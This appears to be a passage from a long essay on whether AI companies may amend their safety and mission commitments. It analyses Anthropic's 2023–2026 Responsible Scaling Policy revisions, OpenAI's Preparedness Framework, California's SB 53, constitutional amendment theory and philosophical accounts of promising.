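California has long protected employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. This does little to help employees who think their employer is doing something dangerous but legal. Thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism of the company over risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns.

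California closed part of the gap with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects those employees when they report a violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. Developers cannot lawfully use a contract, such as an exit agreement, to prevent these reports.

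Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. They must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and share reports with their directors and officers every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

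The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher in the example qualifies if she tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not if she works on making them faster. To be protected, she would have to take her concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with the power to investigate it. SB 53 does not protect a statement to a journalist. It also does not protect a complaint that a company has betrayed its mission, unless the change also creates a catastrophic danger or violates the law.

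### Donors and employees compared

Employees can easily sue over promises made to them, but the law gives them little to enforce if those promises were honest. Donors have nearly the opposite problem, because they may have a strong argument that the charity must keep to its purpose but be unable to bring it to court.

| | Donor | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Main basis for a claim | Terms of the gift, or the charity's purpose clause | Employment contract, or statements made in recruitment |
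| Who can sue | The attorney general, and sometimes the donor | The employee |
| If the organization honestly changes its mind | It may need a court's approval to redirect the gift | It can usually end an open-ended promise after reasonable notice |
| If it never meant the promise | The donor can sue for fraud | She can sue for fraud, and for double damages if she moved and the lie was about the work |
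| What a successful claim brings | Usually, money goes back to the charitable purpose | Compensation for her own losses |

Like a large donor, an employee can improve her position by getting the promise in writing before she commits. Executives' contracts often provide for a payment if the company changes hands. The researcher could have asked for a year's salary, and immediate ownership of her remaining shares, if the nonprofit lost the power to appoint the board before 2030. Because that term has a fixed end date and depends on an event anyone can check, a lab could not cancel it just by giving notice. Few recruits have the bargaining power to get such a clause, though the researchers OpenAI was trying to hire away from Google and Facebook in 2016 might have.

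## Anthropic's safety policy and its amendment procedure

A promise with its own amendment rule gives people more warning than the open-ended promises in the employment cases did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best-documented example in AI. From the first version, anyone considering joining the company could read who had the power to change the policy and what kind of changes to expect. Anthropic amended the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's central commitment, the pledge to pause.

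### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its safety policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities required stricter safeguards. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security that made theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely. Before releasing one, it had to have leading experts try to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail.

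Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

The same document set out how Anthropic could change it. The board of directors had to approve each update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also had to add the change to the published policy before acting on it. Part of this procedure was for routine problems, such as a safety test that raised an alarm but turned out to be too sensitive. In that case, Anthropic had to design a better test and update the policy before it resumed training.

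Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or slightly changing its tests. It described only one situation where it might loosen the rules substantially, an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was close to causing a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic would then loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

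Anthropic could lower a model's safety level if defenses improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but in a footnote it ruled out doing so because competitors had released equally dangerous models. It wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, and wrote that another company's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

None of this limited what the board could approve. Anthropic expected most changes to be small but did not promise that all of them would be, and the emergency clause did not forbid large changes at other times. But a careful reader in 2023 would have concluded that Anthropic might refine the pledge to pause and would give it up only in an extraordinary crisis.

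### Changes before 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but made the details more flexible. According to the change log in version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic replaced many specific requirements with general ones and allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three. Early signs that a model could replicate itself no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically and instead led to more tests and faster preparation.

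Version 2 of Anthropic's policy also widened the exception for emergencies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The developer no longer had to resemble a rogue state, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. If it did so, Anthropic would also invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and conclude that it made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle. They add that the clause was in a footnote, that many people still took the pause commitment as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

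Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, which it now considered needlessly complex. In May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous misuse was more likely to come from users who got around its safeguards. Anthropic explained the change and recorded it in the log, but it narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

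### What replaced the pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which it described as a comprehensive rewrite. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its ASL-3 protections. But stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state's hackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company weakened its commitments about future models, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any protection already in place.

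Anthropic replaced the pledge with new disclosure duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report, which gives the trustees something close to a veto in those cases.

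An appendix contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which at first meant models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
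| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The policy therefore still includes a conditional form of the pause. It does not cover the situation Anthropic considers likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe.

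### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Suppose two companies are about to build equally dangerous models and neither has adequate safeguards. If only one pauses, the world still faces the other's model, and the less careful company sets the pace of development. On these assumptions, the company that pauses falls behind and loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models, without making anyone much safer.

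The argument depends on the second company and the government behaving the same way whether or not the first company paused. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning that prompted others to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has argued that in the current political climate a pause would instead make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and hire. Both predictions are guesses, since no leading developer has tried pausing.

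In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also explained what had gone wrong with the old policy. It had expected that reaching its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence of risk was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, American politics had moved toward competitiveness and away from safety rules.

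Some of the higher requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that the strongest level of security for AI models is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

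Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted incentives. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold meant a ruinous pause, staff had a reason to find that it had not. This is plausible, but the company's record at ASL-3 is evidence against it. Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed that threshold and applied the stricter safeguards anyway. The burden of doing so was reasonable, however. Anthropic rewrote the policy before finding out how it would behave when compliance was very burdensome, which is when a commitment to pause matters most.

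Anthropic had already considered competitors' dangerous models in its 2023 footnote and refused to treat them as an excuse. By 2026, its estimate of how likely others were to follow its example had changed. Anthropic can point to some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Several governments also now require companies to publish safety frameworks, though these laws mostly require disclosure rather than a pause.

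### Whether Anthropic followed its procedure

The rewrite met the formal requirements of 2023 better than it met the expectations Anthropic had set out beside them.

| What Anthropic wrote in 2023 | What happened in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| The board approves each update | It did so "very recently", according to Mowshowitz |
| The board first consults the LTBT | The announcement and change log do not mention it |
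| The published text changes before Anthropic acts on the update | Anthropic published the text on the day it took effect |
| Most updates will be incremental | Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite |
| An extreme emergency could justify substantial loosening | Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" |
| Anthropic would consult governments about such a loosening | The announcement describes no consultation |

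The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose account is the source for the board's approval, does not report how the directors voted. The LTBT's trustees may well have been consulted, but neither document records what they advised or whether any objected. This gap matters because the trustees were the only participants in the procedure who were supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome.

Anthropic changed its policy through its general power to amend, which had fewer conditions than the exceptions it had written for itself and never invoked. The 2023 exception required an emergency and talks with governments, and the 2024 exception applied only when a competitor was passing a threshold or about to. By rewriting the policy in advance, Anthropic did not have to wait for either situation. It kept some of the old duties in the Risk Reports. If it relies on competitors' behavior to justify a risky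 decision, it must describe what it knows about their models and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Anthropic was less clear about what it had removed. Its change log for version 2.0 describes eleven kinds of change under separate headings. For version 3.0, a far bigger revision, the log has two sentences and a link to the announcement, which does not contain the word "pause". Karnofsky called the move away from unilateral pausing the biggest change in the new version. The policy's introduction does acknowledge that the old version required adequate safeguards whatever other developers did, so Anthropic did not hide the change. But people who had relied on the pledge could reasonably expect a plain statement that Anthropic had dropped it.

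Many employees could see drafts similar to the final text for at least three months beforehand, according to Drake Thomas. The procedure did not require any notice to the public, and Anthropic gave none beyond publishing the text on the day it took effect.

### The critics and Karnofsky's replies

Many of the policy's critics do not think Anthropic should have kept it. Employees had told Oliver Habryka that the RSP was binding, but he considers the old version "obviously unworkable" for a company with Anthropic's aims. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, should never have published it, and should answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and he credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the old rules, which he considers more honest than breaking them quietly later.

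On substance, Mowshowitz objects that version 2 let Anthropic respond to a competitor that was crossing a threshold, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross first. He is right about a close race, but he overlooks the commitment to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead. He also argues that the company should stop using the word "commitment", because what remains are "only statements of intent". Habryka makes the same point about the new Risk Reports. If Anthropic failed to deliver on them, he expects its staff would reply that Karnofsky had already written a post explaining that this was not a commitment.

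Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". The 2023 footnote makes this hard to accept. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, gave a more convincing defense. He acknowledged that Anthropic had misjudged what the political environment would be by now, but argued that the new commitments still carry some weight because outsiders can check more of them.

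Karnofsky concedes more than Kaplan. He wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. But he rejects the idea that readers could count on the policy's basic structure staying the same. He says he would never have agreed that only the details would change, because people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and says that a large voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. However, he did not work at Anthropic when it wrote the first version, so his own hopes do not settle what the company promised.

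Critics also asked Karnofsky what the point of a commitment was if the company could revise it at any time. He answered that he had started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and that it took a year of hard work. He wants revisions to take some effort, though less than this one did, and wants people to judge each on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening the policy. That is a sensible way to manage an experimental policy, but Anthropic's staff had described this one differently to outsiders. A slow internal process is also of little use to outsiders, who cannot take part in it.

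Karnofsky considered having Anthropic draft version 3.0 but keep the old pledge in force until it had to invoke the exception. He did not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he decided against it, partly because safety teams needed to know which goals to work toward. Under the old policy, they had to aim for whatever would make the risk very low, even when he saw no realistic way to achieve it, while the Roadmap asks for goals that are ambitious but achievable.

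Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively, mainly because it dropped the pledge to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept the pledge and used the escape clause, or dropped the pledge and explained why. They prefer the last option, because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

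Their comparison supports replacing the pledge but does not excuse the impression Anthropic had let people form, which they also criticize. They also think the company could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. Under the new system, Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

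Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the emphasis on reporting but worried that without the fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

### Four revisions in under five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July 8, 2026, more often than it had revised the old one in 29 months. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on April 2, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations its commitments do not cover. This answered Williams and Freund's question about whether Anthropic would still pause at all, but the wording does not oblige it to pause in those situations.

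Version 3.2, of April 29, strengthened the LTBT. The trustees can now request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must brief them regularly and get their approval for its choice of reviewers, where before it only had to consult them. These powers matter because a body that depends on the company for information cannot supervise it well. However, the trustees' approval is not needed to change the policy itself. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT, much as in 2023.

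Several of the revisions changed the thresholds. In version 3.3, on May 26, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now has to be able to replace the scarce experts such a project would need, rather than just help significantly. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19, whereas before it had to be capable of harm far beyond that, so it is unclear whether the threshold as a whole became easier or harder to reach.

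Version 3.4 narrows the definition of "highly capable." Since version 3.1, a model has qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI was dramatically speeding up AI progress, to about twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Under version 3.4, that rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

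Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year, and a chip shortage would now have slowed it to 6 without AI's help. With that help it runs at 12. This is double 6, so it could meet the test in version 3.1, but under version 3.4 it would have to reach 20. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that AI which merely offsets a slowdown gives little reason to expect it. That is a reasonable technical argument. But both remaining commitments to delay and the main requirement for outside review depend on this definition, so Anthropic made them harder to trigger by tightening it.

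Version 3.4 also changed which employees see the full Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic had promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Now it must show them to at least 200 of those employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some of the information was highly sensitive and that the company was growing. Both are good reasons to limit access, but the company had presented wide access as a safeguard, because employees who read the full report could object if the public version left out something important. The policy does not specify how Anthropic chooses the 200.

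In the same revision, Anthropic agreed to disclose each redaction in its public reports and try to justify it briefly. Staff can still report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. An employee who objects to a policy change therefore has more freedom to speak than OpenAI's departing staff had before May 2024, but cannot block the change.

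### Who can change the LTBT

The LTBT's greatest influence over the RSP comes from its power to appoint directors. The trustees cannot veto a new version, but they can replace directors who approve a bad one. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, with arrangements meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. It holds a special class of shares called Class T. Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement for its planned share sale confirms that these shares generally let the LTBT elect and remove a majority of the board.

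The LTBT has at times held a majority of board seats without having a majority of the sitting directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven seats in early October, four of them belonging to the LTBT. One of those four was vacant, so the LTBT's directors held only three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break ties.

Stockholders may be able to overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement under its original terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" to protect investors. The required supermajority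 would grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

If those terms still apply, agreement between trustees and directors is no longer an option, because the LTBT can now elect a majority of directors. The stockholders' power to override the LTBT is harder to check. In the certificate of incorporation, loops found no such power, only a requirement that the LTBT consent before its special shares are converted into ordinary ones, and inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, likewise described the trust as opaque, but reported that it can stop some company decisions.

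Just before the share sale closes, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders will receive a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. If the trust agreement counts votes the same way, overriding the LTBT would require the founders' support, though they could not do it alone because 50.1% is not a supermajority. Other employees will get shares that can vote only on certain limited matters. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the sale to put increasing pressure on the whole structure.

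A recruit who wanted to know how secure the RSP was would therefore have to look beyond the policy itself. The board can change the policy, the LTBT can change most of the board, and stockholders may be able to change the LTBT. Each of these changes is harder to make than the one before, but the terms for changing the LTBT are the least public.

### Rules for change at OpenAI and in California law

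OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP is called the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allowed it to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

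This is similar to the exception in version 2 of the RSP but stricter in one way, because OpenAI promised to stay ahead of the competitor it was responding to. Readers also know in advance what would trigger a change and what OpenAI would have to do. But the clause limits only changes OpenAI makes under it. OpenAI could still remove the clause by rewriting the framework, as Anthropic rewrote the RSP.

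California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects some employees who report dangers. Companies can still weaken their frameworks, and they can explain the change after making it.

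SB 53 probably did not govern the rewrite of the RSP, because Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. The company published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day the policy took effect, sooner than the law would have required. But because the documents are separate, the promises in the RSP can be broader than the ones California enforces. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the RSP, the attorney general would have no obvious claim under the law's rules on frameworks.

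## When a right to amend makes a change legitimate

OpenAI and Anthropic could both point to rules that allowed them to change their founding documents. OpenAI's first bylaws let its directors rewrite the purpose clause, and Anthropic's first safety policy set out who could revise it and how. An organization with such a rule can argue that the people who joined or gave have nothing to complain about:

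1. They knew, or could easily have found out, that the organization could change its terms.
2. Anyone who accepts a procedure for changing the terms accepts whatever changes it produces.
3. The organization followed the procedure.
4. So the change wronged nobody.

People often accept that a right to amend makes a change legitimate. If a chess club votes to move its meetings to Thursdays, a member who is busy that day may be disappointed, but the club hasn't wronged him. Courts sometimes reach a similar result, as in *Asmus*, where an employer could end an open-ended policy after reasonable notice. But courts decide only what to enforce, so an organization can win in court and still have treated someone badly. The moral argument is much weaker for an AI company than for a chess club.

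### What people knew when they joined

A recruit who reads that the board may amend a safety policy learns that a change is possible, but not how likely it is or how far it might go. She depends on the people hiring her to tell her that. Suppose the policy has an amendment clause on page 20, but her future manager tells her, "If the safeguards aren't ready, we'll pause. That's the point of the policy."

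She should mostly go by what the manager told her. He made a specific statement to influence her decision, and he was better placed than she was to know what the lab intended. Amendment clauses appear in almost every corporate document, so she could learn very little from this one. A lab that wants to rely on the clause later has to make sure its recruiters don't talk as if it didn't exist.

The lab can fairly reply that it can't be bound by every enthusiastic remark its staff make, or there would be no point in writing a policy down. But the reply fails if the leaders knew what staff were telling people, benefited from it and didn't correct it. Anthropic is open to this criticism, because one of its employees admitted that he and many colleagues had made the safety policy sound more ironclad than it was.

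People also form expectations about what an amendment clause is for. A tenant whose lease lets the landlord revise the building's rules from time to time can't complain about a new recycling rule. But if the landlord uses the clause to ban overnight guests, she can reasonably say she never agreed to that, even though she read the clause and he followed it exactly. Anthropic had told its readers in 2023 to expect mostly incremental updates, so they could reasonably make the same objection to a larger change.

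Some people have weaker grounds for complaint when the mission changes, because they knew what the rules allowed and could have asked for stricter ones. Elon Musk was co-chair of OpenAI when it adopted bylaws that let the directors change its purpose, and senior Anthropic staff helped write the policy they later revised.

### Amending a document and replacing it

Constitutional scholars have studied a similar problem, in which a country follows its amendment rules and still ends up with a different kind of state. Many constitutions try to prevent this by making certain provisions unamendable. Such provisions appeared in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 and in 53% of those adopted between 1989 and 2013, according to Yaniv Roznai's *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (2017).

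Roznai argues that the power to amend has limits even when the constitution doesn't list any. The people who make a constitution delegate the power to amend it to some body, such as a parliament. That body holds the power in trust for the purpose of amending the constitution, so it can't use it to destroy the constitution. It can't remove the basic principles either, because the result would be a new constitution under the old name. Courts in India and Colombia have developed similar doctrines.

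Critics object that this doesn't follow, since people could delegate a power without limits. Roznai answers that an agent always remains subordinate to whoever gave it the power. That doesn't quite meet the objection, because people sometimes give an agent complete discretion. His argument works better as a presumption that a general permission to amend something doesn't include the power to abolish it unless whoever gave the permission said so.

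Law professor Richard Albert distinguishes the two kinds of change in *Constitutional Amendment in Constitutional Democracies* (Albert, 2020). He argues that an amendment keeps the constitution coherent with what it was before and does one of four things. It can correct a fault, as the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution did after the presidential election of 1800 ended in a tie. It can elaborate a principle, as the Nineteenth did by extending the vote to women. It can reform a rule without changing the constitution's core, as the Twentieth did by moving the president's inauguration from March to January. Or it can restore something lost, as the Twenty-Second did by limiting presidents to two terms after Franklin Roosevelt broke with that tradition.

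Albert calls a change that goes further a "dismemberment", and compares it to taking the core out of an apple. Here is how his categories might apply to AI organizations:

| Change | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning a safety test that raises false alarms | Corrective amendment | The test now does what its authors intended |
| Adding a safety level for more powerful models | Elaborative amendment | It extends the existing scheme |
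| OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in 2019 | Reformative amendment, arguably | The nonprofit kept its purpose and control |
| Anthropic's April 2026 statement that it would "strongly consider pausing" | Restorative amendment, in part | It brings back some of what the February rewrite removed |
| OpenAI's December 2024 plan | Dismemberment | The nonprofit would have stopped steering AGI |
| Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite | Dismemberment of the policy | The duty to have adequate safeguards no longer held whatever competitors did |

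Anthropic could object to the last row that its real constitution is its certificate of incorporation, which states a broad public benefit. On that view, the safety policy is only a means to that benefit, and rewriting it did not change the core mission. That would be a fair answer to someone who joined because of the company's general purpose, but not to someone who joined because of the pledge to pause.

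*Symposium on “Constitutional Amendment and Dismemberment”* describes dismemberment as "a descriptive concept, not a normative one", so calling a change a dismemberment doesn't make it wrong. Albert classes the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, as a dismemberment. In 1861 Congress had approved an amendment to protect slavery permanently, though only a few states ratified it. Albert counts that one as a true amendment because it fitted a constitution that already protected slavery. The distinction therefore helps settle what people agreed to when they accepted a right to amend, but not whether the change was a good idea.

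Unlike Roznai, Albert opposes making anything unamendable, because it denies people today a say over the rules they live under. His argument assumes that people have a say in amendments. Citizens can debate an amendment and vote for the legislators who decide on it, but OpenAI's donors and most of its employees had no vote on its purpose clause. A board that changes such a clause by itself can't claim to be defending their right to self-government.

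The amendment procedure may also affect how far a change can go. Roznai argues in *Amendment Power, Constituent Power, and Popular Sovereignty* (2017) that an amending body needs fewer limits the more it resembles the people who made the constitution, and that one that works like an ordinary legislature needs more. By the same reasoning, a lab that wins the agreement of its staff, donors and trustees could justify a much larger change than a board acting alone.

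The comparison with constitutions is weak because citizens are supposed to have created the constitution and delegated the power to amend it, but a lab's employees didn't write its safety policy or give its board its powers. A charity is more like a trust, because its directors hold donated assets for a stated purpose. For employees, the comparison with constitutions supports only a more modest point about what "amend" ordinarily means. Someone who accepts that a policy may be amended hasn't accepted that the company may replace it, unless the company makes that clear.

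Holden Karnofsky thinks readers should have expected dramatic changes anyway, but Anthropic could have warned them in a single sentence in 2023.

If a constitution forbids changing a principle but doesn't protect the ban itself, a legislature can get around the limit another way, by repealing the ban first and changing the principle afterward. Portugal's legislature did something close to this in 1989, when it amended the constitution's list of unamendable principles and dropped collective ownership of the means of production. Roznai regards such maneuvers as a "fraud upon the constitution" and thinks judges should read every such ban as also forbidding its own repeal.

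Anthropic raised a milder version of the problem when it used its general power to amend instead of the exceptions it had written for loosening its safeguards. Its policies did not rule this out, so it would be unfair to call it fraud. But a reader could reasonably have expected Anthropic to use the exceptions for a change of that kind, since there was otherwise little point in writing them.

### A procedure that one side controls

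A friend who promises to drive you to the airport unless his car breaks down has made a promise with an exception. If he promises to drive you unless he decides not to, he is as free as he was before he spoke. Thomas Hobbes made the general point in the seventeenth century that a person can't be bound only to himself, because "he that can bind, can release" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises*, 2008).

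An amendment procedure that needs only the board's approval is uncomfortably close to the second promise. The board can truthfully say it followed every step, but that means little if no step could have stopped it. Albert gives the extreme example of China, which strictly followed its constitution's amendment rules when it abolished presidential term limits in 2018. He also warns that authoritarian governments sometimes write impressive amendment rules for the goodwill they bring. A company that gains recruits and a good reputation by seeming to be bound faces a similar but much weaker temptation.

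Still, a procedure that one side controls can be worth having. If a board must publish a change before acting on it, it can't quietly ignore its own policy when a deadline approaches. A public log lets outsiders compare versions, and a formal vote makes particular directors responsible. The process may also slow a change, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, but it can't protect anyone who still disagrees with the board when the process ends.

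Consultation helps if the people consulted know something the board doesn't, or if the board would be embarrassed to overrule them. A board might consult five independent trustees about dropping a safety pledge, hear objections from four of them, and drop it anyway. If the advice stays private, employees and donors can't distinguish this from a change that all five trustees supported. If the trustees can publish their objection, the board has to answer it, and employees can consider it when they decide whether to stay.

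Trustees may also have other powers that make a board listen. Because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can replace directors, its advice carries more weight than an ordinary advisory committee's. But trustees might hesitate to take such a drastic step over a disagreement about one policy. A right to block specific changes, such as the removal of a pause commitment, would be easier to use and easier for a recruit to understand.

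### Why promises bind and who can cancel them

Even if an organization followed a good procedure, it might still have wronged someone by breaking a promise to them. Whether it did depends partly on why promises are binding, and philosophers disagree about that.

T. M. Scanlon bases the duty to keep a promise on assurance. Suppose a lab deliberately leads a recruit to expect that a nonprofit will always control it. The lab knows she wants to be sure of this, tries to assure her, and has good reason to think it has succeeded, and both of them know all of this. Under what Scanlon calls Principle F, the lab must then keep the nonprofit in control unless she consents to a change or there is some special justification. Scanlon derives this principle from a more general duty not to manipulate people unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his view, unlike Judith Jarvis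 Thomson's, doesn't require a loss from relying on the promise, so the recruit wouldn't have to show that she lost money.

On Scanlon's account, an amendment clause matters because it affects what the lab led an employee or donor to expect. If the lab told them plainly that nonprofit control would last until the board decided otherwise, it assured them of very little and so owes them very little. But if it put the clause in a document while assuring them in conversation that nonprofit control was permanent, the clause doesn't reduce what the lab owes them.

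The other account is based on authority. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a promise gives the person who receives it a kind of temporary authority over the promisor's choice, and David Owens has argued that people want this authority for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, it is up to me, not you, whether you have to drive me.

This creates a dilemma for a lab that claims an unlimited right to amend. If it gave its recruits authority over some matter, such as nonprofit control, only they can release it from that commitment. If it kept all the authority for itself, it never made them a promise, and it shouldn't have used words like "commit". The lab can avoid the dilemma by reserving a limited right, for example to change a pledge only in an emergency or only if independent trustees agree. Then it has made a real promise, but it has to stay within those limits.

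The two accounts give different answers about someone who never believed the lab. Scanlon discusses a similar case, in which a friend has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. On the assurance account, it is hard to see how the lab could owe the skeptic anything, since it never assured her. On the authority account, her low expectations don't matter, because she accepted the promise and so is the one who can cancel it.

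Under both accounts, if a lab made the same promise to 100 researchers and 70 of them consent to dropping it, those 70 have released the lab and it still owes the other 30. But it can't pause development, or keep a nonprofit in charge, for those 30 alone. If it needed everyone's consent, a single researcher could stop a change that the other 99 wanted.

A majority can sometimes release an organization from a promise on everyone's behalf. Margaret Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment, which the parties make together. If a lab had made an agreement with its staff as a body, such as a union, that body could presumably cancel it under its usual rules. But AI labs have mostly recruited people one at a time, and none of those recruits agreed to let future colleagues waive the assurances the lab had given them.

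A good enough reason can override the promise to the 30 without canceling it. Suppose I promise to meet you for lunch and miss it because I am taking an injured stranger to the hospital. I did the right thing, but I still owe you a call and an explanation. If you had told me that lunch didn't matter, I would owe you nothing. A lab that changes its mission for good reasons but without everyone's consent still owes something to the people who didn't agree, but the argument from amendability treats them as if they had released the lab from its promise.

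Public pledges are harder to fit into either account, because it isn't clear who received them. A published safety policy is addressed to everybody, including people who have never heard of it. It may be more like an oath, which Kyle Fruh thinks can bind someone even if nobody receives it. If that is right, nobody can release a company from such a pledge. Breaking it might be wrong even if it wrongs no readers except those the company encouraged to depend on it.

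Seana Shiffrin looks to the relationship between the two people to explain why promises bind. She thinks neither disappointed expectations nor the promisor's own will can fully explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as connecting the power to promise with relationships of "equal respect". This fits a complaint that employees often make about changes of mission. Many of them could accept the new terms, but they object that the company sought their trust when hiring and then changed its mission without asking them.

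### Reasons to let an organization change

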